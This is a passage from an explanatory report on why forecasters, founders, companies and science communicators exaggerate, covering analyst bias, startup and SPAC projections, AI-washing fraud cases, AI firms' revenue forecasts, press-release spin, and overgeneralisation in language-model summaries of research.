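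Analysts have their own reasons to cooperate with managers. Ke and Yu (2006) found evidence that analysts bias forecasts to please managers and get better access to private information, whether or not their employer has an investment banking business. According to research described by Washington University in St. Louis, analysts kept their earnings forecasts low enough for companies to beat but gave clients good news in the text of their reports and in their share-price targets. People who saw only the earnings forecasts were left with a more pessimistic view than clients.

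Competition can also make forecasts more honest. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) cites a study of brokerage mergers which found that analysts' bias tends to be smaller when there is more competition among them. Their situation differs from that of the ten teams because several analysts forecast the same company's earnings, so an inflated figure stands out and the others can correct it. Each team in the grant contest forecasts its own finishing date, about which its rivals know little.

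### Bold forecasts and safe ones

Forecasters who want publicity have a reason to disagree with everyone else. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists who all have the same information but are paid partly for the attention they attract. In the model, attention goes to whoever turns out to be right, and those who made the same correct forecast share it.

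Suppose ten economists agree that growth has a 60% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 1% and a 20% chance of being 3%, and that those who forecast correctly split a prize. If all ten forecast 2%, each can expect 6% of the prize, a tenth of 60%. An economist who alone switches to 3% can expect 20%. Others will also switch to 1% or 3% until six forecast 2%, two forecast 1% and two forecast 3%. Each can then expect 10%, so nobody gains by moving, and the published forecasts differ even though all ten economists hold the same beliefs about growth.

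Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth from 1976 to 1995. They expected industrial companies, which use forecasts for planning, to care most about accuracy, and independent consultants to care most about publicity. The consultants' forecasts differed from the average by 0.82 percentage points, and the industrial companies' by 0.37. Forecasts that stood out tended to be less accurate. Over the whole period, the average forecast was more accurate than those of 37 of the 38 firms with long records.

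However, publicity spread the consultants' forecasts out in both directions rather than making them consistently too high or too low. A desire for attention would therefore lead some people to say a technology is two years away and others to say it will never come. The public would hear a one-sided error only if journalists or investors preferred one kind of bold forecast, which would be a selection effect.

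A forecaster who wants to seem well informed may make a safer forecast instead. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) explains why with a model that applies equally well to technology. Suppose the conventional view puts a device ten years away, and an engineer's private evidence points to four. If both deserve equal weight, her honest forecast is seven years.

Her listeners also know that the conventional view is ten years, so if she forecasts seven, they can work out that her private evidence pointed to four. She expects the answer to be about seven, so evidence pointing to four would look poor. She would rather they thought her evidence pointed to seven, and to give that impression she has to forecast 8.5 years, halfway between seven and ten.

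Sensible listeners will realise this and stop taking her exact number at face value. In the model, her wish to look like a good forecaster means she can credibly tell them only roughly what she knows, such as that the device will come sooner than most people think.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also analyse a contest in which only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize. The engineer then gains by moving away from the crowd, and with many competitors her best forecast is about 6.3 years. A forecaster whose private evidence pointed to a later date would exaggerate in that direction.

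Real economists appear to behave more like contestants. Marinovic and colleagues analysed 1,318 forecasts of US growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. They estimated that the economists gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 it would have had in an honest forecast.

Overconfidence is another possible explanation, because overconfident economists would also trust their own information too much. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) shows more generally that standard tests can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one who is harmed more by errors in one direction. Marinovic and colleagues also found that forecasts in an anonymous survey were even more spread out than named ones. This counts against any theory in which economists exaggerate to get noticed, although many may simply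 submit forecasts to the anonymous survey that they have already published.

### When reputation keeps forecasters honest

Reputation limits bias best when forecasts are exact, frequent and soon checked. Analysts' earnings forecasts meet all three conditions, and accuracy helped analysts' careers. Their forecasts were still biased, so forecasters who face weaker checks could easily be more biased.

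The press often gives forecasters more credit for success than blame for failure. *Business Week* printed a profile and photograph of the economist whose forecast had been closest the year before. Laster and colleagues note that reporters had good reason not to publicize the worst forecasters, who were taking part for free and might stop. When the press rewards lucky guesses and ignores bad ones, *k* is small and forecasters risk little by being bold.

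Bad forecasts are also riskier for some forecasters than for others. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Inexperienced analysts were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, even when those forecasts were no less accurate. Marinovic and colleagues cite evidence that older and more established economic forecasters make more extreme and less accurate forecasts. The forecasters the public knows best may therefore have the least to fear from being wrong.

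The check also weakens as forecasts look further ahead. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that people stop holding a speaker to a forecast, because the speaker has changed jobs or the audience has forgotten. The chance that they still hold the speaker to it is 81% after two years, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. With *g* at 2 and *k* at 4, the best exaggeration grows from 0.6 years for a two-year forecast to 1.4 years for a ten-year one and 4.1 years for a twenty-year one. Vagueness also increases the best exaggeration, because vague claims are hard to check even over short periods.

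Weak checks do not always make forecasts too early, though. Marinovic and colleagues point out that forecasters who cared only about their reputation would repeat the conventional view if nobody could ever observe the outcome. They also cite evidence that analysts make more similar forecasts when they are forecasting further ahead. A researcher's timeline for AGI may therefore depend partly on what respected colleagues already believe, which would make it earlier in some circles and later in others.

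## Startup fundraising and late products

Start-up founders forecast their own companies' results, often years ahead, for people who are deciding whether to give them money. They have more to gain from optimism than stock analysts, who forecast other companies' results, and they face weaker checks, because analysts learn within months whether they were right. We should therefore expect founders' forecasts to be more inflated. Studies of such forecasts mostly find this inflation, but some of their averages make the size of the bias look more certain than it is.

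### Why investors want a big story

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and expect to lose money on many of them. *In praise of failure* (2016), by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, reported figures from Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds. About half of the funds' investments lost money, and about 6% produced some 60% of the returns.

Suppose a fund can invest $1 million in one of two companies. The first has a 50% chance of returning $3 million and otherwise returns nothing, so its average return is $1.5 million. The second has only a 5% chance of success but would return $100 million, so its average return is $5 million, which makes it the better investment even though it will probably fail.

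A founder who wants the fund's money therefore has to show how big her company could become. This isn't dishonest, but a plan for the best case looks just like a forecast. Her spreadsheet shows revenue of $80 million in year five, usually without the caveat "if nearly everything goes well". An experienced investor will assume that caveat, but a new employee may not.

Venture capital also affects the dates founders give. Investors usually provide money in rounds, each enough for perhaps 18 months to two years, and the founder has to reach a milestone, such as a working prototype or a first paying customer, to raise the next one. This protects investors, who can stop funding a company that isn't making progress. But a founder with 18 months of cash can't easily promise a product in 30 months, even if that is what her engineers expect. An early date also helps her hire people who will accept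 shares in place of some salary, and it gives customers a reason to wait for her product when a rival's is already on sale.

### Why investors reward exaggeration they expect

Venture capitalists know that founders' projections are too high. In a survey of several hundred, they estimated that only 28% of the companies they backed met their projections. About a fifth of the firms surveyed did not forecast companies' cash flows, rising to 31% among firms that specialise in very young companies.

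If investors discount every projection, a founder who gives an honest one will look worse than she is, as in the grant contest described earlier. Investors also have other reasons to prefer high numbers. Collewaert, Vanacker and colleagues (2021) interviewed European investors and the heads of companies they had backed for *The sandwich game*. One investor worried that a cautious plan would become a self-fulfilling prophecy and slow the company. Another said of companies' forecasts, "the more ambitious they are, the more I like it".

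Founders were aware of the pressure to forecast high revenue. One showed the researchers a forecast of 8 million for 2023 and called it "an engineered number". He said there was a rationale behind it, but it also had to be high enough. He felt "almost forced to lie", because a forecast of 3 million would have left him with no money.

An investor may also care less about whether a story is true than about whether the next investor will believe it. More than 90% of the venture capitalists in the survey thought "unicorns", private companies valued at over $1 billion, were overvalued. Those who had invested in unicorns were as likely to think so as those who had not. Perhaps the unicorn investors had bought early at a lower price, or expected somebody else to pay more.

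Exaggeration can still hurt a founder later. *Entrepreneurial Storytelling, Future Expectations, and the Paradox of Legitimacy* (Garud, Schildt and Lant, 2014) argues that a new company has no track record, so its founder wins people's confidence with a story about the future. People later judge her by the expectations the story set. Since the future is uncertain, she will probably miss some of them and lose the legitimacy she gained from the story. She then has to revise the story to explain the disappointment and give people a reason to stay.

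Collewaert and colleagues studied revenue forecasts that a large European venture capital firm required at the start of each year from the companies it owned shares in. The firm also recorded the companies' actual revenue. The researchers analysed 320 forecasts from 82 companies, then repeated the analysis with 148 forecasts that 51 companies had given to an investor in another country. The forecasts were private and looked only one year ahead. Companies overestimated their next year's revenue by 22% on average, according to Vlerick Business School's *Founders are more cautious in their financial forecasts for investors than non-founders*.

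The investors were more likely to move a company into a higher risk category after a more inflated forecast, and Collewaert and colleagues found no evidence that inflated forecasts helped companies raise another round. An optimistic story may therefore help a company most before the first investment, when the investor has no earlier forecasts to compare with results.

The study also gives some evidence about motives. Founders overestimated revenue by 15%, and hired chief executives by 27%. If optimism bias explained the errors, founders should have overestimated more, given their reputation as dreamers. Collewaert and colleagues think founders worry more about losing investors' trust because they expect to depend on the same investors for years. Another possible explanation is that boards tend to hire outside chief executives when a company is in trouble and revenue is about to disappoint.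 The researchers tried to correct for differences between the two kinds of company and supported their own explanation with experiments, but neither step fully rules out the alternative.

### How far off the forecasts are

Forecasts get worse the further ahead they go. Armstrong, Davila, Foster and Hand (2007) studied one- to five-year forecasts that private American companies had given to VentureOne, a database of businesses seeking venture capital. IESE Insight's *Profiting from prediction bias*, a summary from Davila's business school, reports that the forecasts overstated profits by an average of 35% one year ahead, 67% three years ahead and 122% five years ahead.

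One year ahead, the companies forecast too little revenue and too little spending. IESE Insight argues that this was deliberate. Low spending makes a company look careful with money, and modest early revenue shows why it needs funding. But five years ahead, where investors want to see a huge business, the revenue forecasts were far too high.

The pattern may not be general, however. In data on German start-ups, Sönke Sievers found that companies' forecasts overstated both revenue and spending at every horizon from one to five years, with no sign of strategic understatement in the first year. Founders with previous start-up experience made more biased forecasts, which counts against naivety as the explanation, though people who start a second company may just be unusually optimistic.

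Bias was largest where outsiders would find it hardest to detect. Armstrong and colleagues compared biotechnology companies, whose value lies mostly in patents and research, with retailers, which investors can easily compare with other businesses. Biotechnology companies' revenue forecasts were 49% too high at one year and 305% too high at five. Retailers' forecasts were 41% too low at one year and only 3% too high at five. This fits the model of exaggeration in the previous section, because exaggeration is less risky when it is less likely to be checked. But drug development is also much less predictable than retail, so even honest biotechnology forecasts would miss by more.

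### Companies that listed through SPACs

For a few years, many young American companies published long-range forecasts because they were joining the stock market by merging with a special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC. A SPAC is a listed company with no business of its own. Its organiser, the sponsor, raises money from the public and then has 18 to 24 months to find a private company to merge with. The sponsor typically receives a fifth of the SPAC's shares, but these are worth nothing if there is no merger. *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar, 2023) cites research that puts sponsors' average gain at $51 million. Sponsors can profit from a merger even if the shares then fall, so they have little reason to question the company's projections.

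Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, collected projections from two decades of SPAC mergers. About 80% of the companies gave at least one projection, and the projections extended nearly four years ahead on average. Companies had met only 35% of the revenue forecasts that were old enough to check.

The researchers also compared the projections with the actual growth of young companies that had recently listed in the ordinary way. The SPAC companies projected average revenue growth of 116% a year, while the ordinary listings grew by 41%. To meet its five-year projection, the average SPAC company would have had to grow faster than about 97% of the ordinary listings.

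Only 38% of the companies issued any forecast in the year after the merger, and those forecasts extended an average of about seven months ahead. The companies still knew as much about their prospects as before, but they no longer needed shareholders to approve the deal. The drop in forecasting is good evidence that they had published long-range forecasts to win that approval, though it doesn't show how much they had inflated them.

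Figures from Dambra and colleagues show how difficult this is to measure. Companies' revenue forecasts for the first year after the merger were 119% too high on average, but the median forecast was only about 5% too high. Half of the forecasts fell between 5% too low and 35% too high.

Honest forecasts can produce a similar gap. Imagine five companies that each have a 20% chance of earning $50 million and an 80% chance of earning $5 million. Each forecasts its average outcome, $14 million. If one succeeds, the five together earn $70 million, which matches their combined forecast. Yet four of the forecasts are 180% too high and the fifth is 72% too low, so the average error is an overestimate of about 130%. Percentages of actual revenue exaggerate errors at companies that earned very little, and a low success rate is normal where a few companies do extremely well. These companies forecast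 only the average, but the range of possible outcomes would have been more useful to investors.

Some of the SPAC results look less innocent. Dambra and colleagues sorted companies by projected revenue growth. In the top quarter of companies, the first-year forecast was 387% too high on average, compared with 26% in the bottom quarter. In the days around the announcement, share prices rose more for companies with bolder projections, and small investors bought more of their shares. Large investors showed no consistent response. Over the year after their mergers, shares in the top quarter fell behind those of similar companies by 61%, and 28% of that group faced class-action lawsuits alleging misleading statements, compared with 9% of the bottom quarter.

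Companies that projected fast growth were also much younger, and most had reported no previous revenue. Dambra and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the kind of company making it. Still, it was small investors who paid for the boldest projections, and they are the least able to discount them.

### Late products

Crowdfunding allows a different test, because founders promise a product by a particular month. On Kickstarter, the best-known site, people pay for things that don't exist yet. *The dynamics of crowdfunding* (Mollick, 2014) described more than 48,500 projects with combined funding of over $237 million, and found that over 75% of the successful design and technology projects it checked were late. *Identifying challenges in crowdfunded product development*, a review of 144 funded hardware campaigns, similarly found that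 no more than 32% delivered on time. Late products were also more likely to lack features that backers expected.

Most of the founders did deliver something eventually. Mollick's *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter*, based on a later survey of 47,188 backers, estimated that about 9% of funded projects never delivered, with a possible range of 5% to 14%. Fraud can explain only a small part of the lateness, because a swindler has no reason to ship the product.

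The planning fallacy is one obvious explanation, because many of the founders had never manufactured anything. Another is success, since projects that raised more money, especially compared with their goal, tended to be later. A founder who plans to make 200 watches by hand and receives orders for 20,000 has to find a factory. Money usually helps a technology arrive sooner, but here it came with thousands of extra customers. The original date may have been a fair estimate for the project the founder had planned.

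Established companies sometimes have a more calculating reason to name an early date. An announcement can persuade customers to wait and rivals not to start work on a similar product. Microsoft announced Windows in November 1983 for release the following spring, and shipped it in November 1985, about a year and a half late. People in the industry call a product announced long before it exists "vaporware".

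In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Bayus, Jain and Rao asked whether companies deliberately announce products that will ship late. They built a model in which a company can discourage rivals by announcing a product early, then compared the model's predictions with software announcements from the 1980s and 1990s. They concluded that some vaporware was deliberate, though software is also notoriously hard to schedule. The tactic can reduce a company's current sales, because customers waiting for the new version stop buying the old one, but a start-up with no product doesn't face that risk.

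### Where exaggeration becomes fraud

When a founder sells shares in a battery company, for example, American law treats her statements differently depending on how specific they are and whether they concern the present or the future.

If a founder says her battery will change the world, courts will probably call it "puffery", praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. If she says she expects to ship in 2028, she is making a forward-looking statement, and once her company is listed, the legal "safe harbour" described at the start of this report can protect her. If she says the battery has already powered a car for 500 miles, and knows that it hasn't, she is lying about a fact, and no cautionary language will protect her.

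The safe harbour does not cover private companies or ordinary stock market listings. The legal scholar Amanda Rose notes that publishing projections is therefore too risky for companies listing in the ordinary way, so they keep them private. The safe harbour did not exclude mergers, so companies merging with a SPAC believed they could publish theirs safely. In January 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules that ended the safe harbour for SPAC mergers.

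The most famous start-up fraud cases largely concerned claims about the present. Theranos, a blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million from investors. According to the SEC, its founder Elizabeth Holmes falsely told them that the American military was using its devices in Afghanistan. She also told them that Theranos would have more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, but it had little more than $100,000. An error that large, made so close to the date, is hard to explain by optimism. At her trial Holmes admitted adding drug companies' logos to reports that Theranos itself had written. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors, and the judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

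Nikola, which planned to build electric and hydrogen trucks, went public through a SPAC in 2020. It had earlier published a video of its first truck apparently driving along a road. The truck could not move under its own power, and the company had filmed it rolling down a hill. A jury convicted the founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in 2022 for misleading small investors about the truck and other supposed achievements. He received a four-year sentence, but President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

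If Milton had said only that Nikola would have working trucks by 2022, and had been wrong, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case, because they would have needed to prove that he did not believe the forecast. The law therefore does more to deter founders from faking a demonstration than from naming an unrealistic date.

### False claims to use AI

Some companies have claimed to use AI that they didn't have, a practice regulators call "AI washing". In March 2024 the SEC announced its first AI-washing settlements, with two investment advisers. Delphia had told clients that it used their personal data in a system that could predict which companies were "about to make it big", but it had not built the system. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not support the claim. The two firms paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying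 the findings.

Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $40 million and told investors that the app's AI could complete purchases on any online shop. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with fraud, alleging that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines were completing the orders by hand.

Saniger allegedly lied about what his software could already do, which mattered to investors because of what it implied about the company's future. Software that completes purchases can serve ten times as many customers at little extra cost, while a company that employs people to do it needs roughly ten times as many workers. A founder who hides those workers can make an ordinary business look like one that could return a hundred times the investment.

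Regulators have also pursued companies whose AI existed but did less than the companies claimed. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, another company that had listed through a SPAC. Presto had said its drive-through ordering system removed the need for people to take orders, but people were helping with most of them. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, took action against DoNotPay over its claim to offer a "robot lawyer". In August 2025 the commission sued Air AI, which had told small businesses its software could replace their sales staff.

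These cases show that some AI companies lied about their products, but they are weak evidence of how common this is, since regulators choose cases they expect to win. They are also weak evidence about frontier developers, whose models millions of people can try.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic told investors

Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known AI start-ups, has grown faster than forecasters expected. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), reported that superforecasters had expected the companies' combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By his count, it had passed $100 billion by July.

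Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which makes a growing company look bigger than its total for the year would. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, but its annualised revenue at the end of that year was more than $20 billion. Comparing a projection of one kind with a result of the other would be badly misleading.

The table compares like with like, using projections that Reuters and *The New York Times* reported at the time.

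| Company | What it projected | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 billion of revenue in 2024 | Late 2022 | About $3.7 billion |
| OpenAI | $11.6 billion of revenue in 2025 | September 2024 | About $13 billion |
| Anthropic | More than $850 million of annualised revenue by the end of 2024 | Late 2023 | About $1 billion |

All three projections were too low. The timing of a projection also matters. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* cites OpenAI's projection of $3.7 billion for 2024, which was almost exactly right, but OpenAI made it when most of the year was over.

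Anthropic's projections for 2026 also seem to have been cautious. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Anthropic was aiming for annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026. For the pair to have reached $100 billion by July, either Anthropic must have passed the top of that range or OpenAI must have more than tripled its revenue in seven months, to at least $74 billion.

Both companies were raising money when they made these projections, so they had the usual reasons to inflate them. The numbers may have come out low because the companies did not foresee the demand, in which case they could have exaggerated what they believed and still been too cautious. They also had a reason to project cautiously, because they expected to return to investors repeatedly, and a company that beats its last projection can ask for a higher price. Both were private until Anthropic's public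 offering in November 2026, and outsiders knew their projections mainly from leaks, which may not be representative.

We are also looking at these two companies because they succeeded. The start-up Humane hoped to sell 100,000 of its wearable AI pins in the first year. *The New York Times* reported in June 2024 that Humane had received about 10,000 orders, and in 2025 the company stopped selling the pin and sold most of its assets to HP. A fair test would collect the projections of every AI company that raised money in, say, 2023, but nobody has published one. If AI start-ups resemble other venture-backed companies, most of them missed their projections, even though the two largest beat theirs.

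High revenue also does not mean that a company makes a profit. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate that OpenAI would not bring in more cash than it spent until 2029. Still, the revenue figures are evidence against the idea that frontier developers' sales forecasts are always inflated. Customers' payments are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of their leaders' forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

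## Exaggeration in press releases and science news

Exaggeration is easier to measure in science news than in a founder's forecast, which can take years to check. The researchers have already published their evidence, so anyone can compare it with the news story. The incentives are similar. Universities compete for money and prestige, and journalists compete for readers.

### From paper to headline

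Suppose researchers follow 3,000 adults for ten years and find that tea drinkers had slightly fewer strokes than the other participants, though the difference could be due to chance. The table is an invented example of how this finding might reach the public.

| Step | Wording | What changed | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Tea drinkers had slightly fewer strokes, possibly by chance; the difference was clearer among women | | |
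| Abstract | Women who drank tea had fewer strokes | The weak main result is gone | The researchers, whose finding is easier to publish |
| Press release | Tea may protect women from strokes | Tea is now a possible cause | The university and the researchers, who want coverage |
| News story | Tea protects women from strokes | "May" is gone | The reporter, who has a simpler story |
| Headline | Drink tea to avoid a stroke | The finding is now advice for everyone | The news outlet, which wants readers |

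Each change is small, and nobody has invented a number. But tea drinkers might smoke less than other people, in which case taking up tea would not protect anyone.

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases about health research and 668 related news stories with the original papers. The press releases were issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011. A press release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper in giving advice, inferring cause from correlation, or drawing conclusions about people from research on animals or cells.

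| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but most of the exaggeration in their stories was already in the press releases. At these rates, about 70% of the stories that overstated a causal claim, and about 85% of those that overstated animal research, were based on press releases that did too.

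Scientists usually help to draft press releases and approve them before they go out. Sumner and colleagues therefore hold scientists, rather than press officers, mostly responsible for the exaggeration. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists admitted that press releases about their own work went further than the science justified.

Researchers and press officers said they sometimes left out any mention of animals to avoid revealing that a university had an animal laboratory, so some of the exaggeration had nothing to do with publicity. Many British universities later committed to openness about animal research. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) then repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The share that overstated animal research had fallen from 36% to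 21%, and Bratton and colleagues think the commitment was probably the reason.

In the repeat study, news stories again followed press releases closely on causal claims and animal research, but not on advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect their measure of advice was poor. If a paper linked chocolate to better health and the press office added a warning not to eat too much of it, the warning counted as exaggeration.

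### Spin that starts in the abstract

Both studies used the paper as the standard, so they would miss any exaggeration in the paper itself. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) also checked the papers themselves. It looked for "spin" in press releases about 70 randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Spin meant reporting that emphasises a treatment's benefits, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, researchers might highlight one group of patients who improved when the trial's main result showed no clear effect.

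Spin appeared in the conclusions of 40% of the abstracts and in 47% of the press releases. News stories covered 41 of the trials, and about half of those stories contained spin. Of the press releases for trials whose abstracts had spin, 93% also had spin, compared with 17% of the other press releases.

Spin also affected what readers concluded. Assessors who read the full papers judged 54% of the treatments beneficial, while those who read only the press releases judged 79% beneficial. The sample was small, and two reviewers working separately agreed only moderately well on what counted as spin.

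Press releases about commercially funded trials were no more likely to contain spin than those about other trials, and it made no difference whether a press officer had written the release. An incentive that nearly all researchers share, such as the need to publish, would fit this pattern better than commercial funding. So would researchers' sincere enthusiasm for a treatment they had spent years testing.

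### Does exaggeration win coverage?

Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggeration helps a press release get into the news, which is the obvious reason to exaggerate. Among press releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The gap was also 7 percentage points for advice and for animal research, and none of the three differences was statistically significant.

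Bratton and colleagues found gaps of 12, 1 and 9 points, which were not significant either, and concluded that exaggeration appears not to increase coverage. That conclusion is a little too strong, because all six differences favoured the exaggerated releases and the samples were too small to rule out a gain of 20 points. Bratton and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of 129 press releases in which the exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. But when researchers gave trainee journalists press releases that differed only in the strength of the claim and the presence of a caveat, neither affected which stories they chose. The trainees cared more about the topic and the size of the audience.

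Scientists who overestimate how much publicity exaggeration brings will exaggerate even if it gains them nothing, because people respond to the gain they expect. If it does gain them nothing, telling them so might help. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of press releases about correlational research overstated the evidence for causation in 2014, and 13% did in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues had published their widely reported results. Press officers may have learned that exaggeration doesn't bring more publicity, or that somebody was checking. The samples were small enough that the fall could also be due to chance.

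### What a randomised trial adds

None of these comparisons can show that exaggeration in press releases affects the news. A press officer and a journalist might each exaggerate a study linking chocolate to better memory, even if the journalist never saw the press release. Exaggerated releases may also have been about duller research, which would hide any extra coverage the exaggeration brought.

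*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) addressed both problems by randomly assigning real press releases to different edits. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 releases shortly before publication. For some, the researchers suggested matching the headline and main claims to the evidence, using words like "may" for correlational studies and allowing "causes" for experiments. For others, they added a sentence explaining whether the study could establish cause and effect. A third group got both changes, and a control group got only a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse the changes.

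The changes to press releases were assigned at random, so the groups should have been similar in everything else, including how tempting the research was to exaggerate. Any difference in the news beyond chance must therefore come from the changes. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had suggested more accurate claims and 52% when they had not, a statistically significant difference. The main claims in the stories improved by only 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

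The effect was small partly because the press offices had already become more careful. Among releases about correlational research, 70% of headlines were suitably cautious without a suggestion from the researchers, and 76% were with one. The trial therefore compared two very similar sets of press releases.

Adams and colleagues also compared press releases by their final wording, regardless of the group each had been randomly assigned to, and found much larger gaps. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% when it did not. When the release explained whether the study could show cause and effect, one in five news stories did too, compared with almost none when it didn't. But press offices had partly chosen this wording, so these figures have the same weakness as those from 2014.

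The trial is therefore direct evidence that the wording of a press release can change headlines, but it doesn't show by how much. The improvement in headlines came mainly from the group that received both changes. When the researchers suggested only more accurate claims, headlines were no better than in the control group.

More accurate claims did not reduce coverage in the trial, where 55% of press releases in each group made the news. This is better evidence than the earlier studies provided, because the research in the two groups should have been equally newsworthy. But the releases differed so little between the groups that the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

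### Promotional language in grant applications

Enthusiastic wording in a paper can originate in the grant application, before the research has been done. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* cites an estimate that biomedical researchers spend 20 to 34 days on each application, and suggests that they may reuse the wording of successful ones in their papers. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* found that promotional language became more common between 1985 and 2020 in successful applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

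Testing whether this language is associated with success requires rejected applications as well as funded ones. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, obtained more than 11,000 funded and rejected applications to the NIH and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. They counted how often each used any of 139 promotional words, such as "revolutionary" and "unprecedented". After accounting for applicants' past grants and publications, they estimated that the chance of funding from the foundation rose from 14% for applications with the fewest promotional words to 22% for those with the most.

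On average, promotional words made up 1.02% of the text in funded applications to the foundation and 0.98% in rejected ones, a difference of only about one word in an application of typical length.

Better ideas may also justify stronger language. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) found that grant applications with more promotional words tended to combine earlier research in more unusual ways, a common measure of novelty. When those applications won funding, the resulting papers tended to appear in more influential journals. Peng and colleagues also replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms. A language model rated most of the edited applications as less positive, but this does not show that human reviewers would have rejected them.

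Counting promotional words is a crude way to detect overpromising. The list of 139 words includes "important", "accurate" and "relevant", which are often true of the research. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in National Institutes of Health Funding Opportunity Announcements* found that the NIH uses 138 of them in its own calls for applications, so a scientist who promises "transformative" research may be repeating what the funder asked for.

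### Summaries by language models

Many people now ask a chatbot to summarise research, which adds another step between the paper and the reader. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes that make a claim broader: a result about the people in a study becoming a statement about people in general, "reduced" becoming "reduces", and a finding becoming a recommendation.

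For example, one paper reported that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary generated by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" and omitted the 26-week period.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the prompt, while summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies usually increased overgeneralisation, raising ChatGPT-4o's rate from 45% to 60%.

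Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models with experts who had summarised the same medical articles for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. The gap might have been smaller if the human summaries had come from university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate.

One possible cause resembles the pressure on press officers. Developers train models partly on how people rate the models' answers, and raters may prefer answers that sound confident and widely useful. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this explanation but did not test it.

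In their study, newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones, but the newest dated from early 2025. Nobody seems to have published the same test on the far more capable models of late 2026, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found no distortions in 75 answers from GPT-5 and 75 from Gemini 2.5 Pro about papers on microbes and cancer. But the models left out some information that experts included, and omitting details is a common way to make a claim too broad. *Generics in science communication* (2026) warns that chatbots may still summarise findings more broadly than the scientists who made them would accept.

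### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

AI companies also announce their own scientific results. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed these problems, and some have gone unsolved for decades. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a database of them, which had 1,103 problems according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*.

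Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the ten problems. Bloom had listed them as open only because he didn't know about the papers. Weil deleted the post.

The claim had grown in stages, like the finding about tea. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces it to a modest post about a problem that mathematicians had solved 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote, accurately, that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Weil changed this to "previously unsolved", which was false. The Decoder pointed out that his wording suggested GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself.

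Finding forgotten solutions was still useful. A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) presented literature search as one of the model's strengths and put its new research results in a separate chapter.

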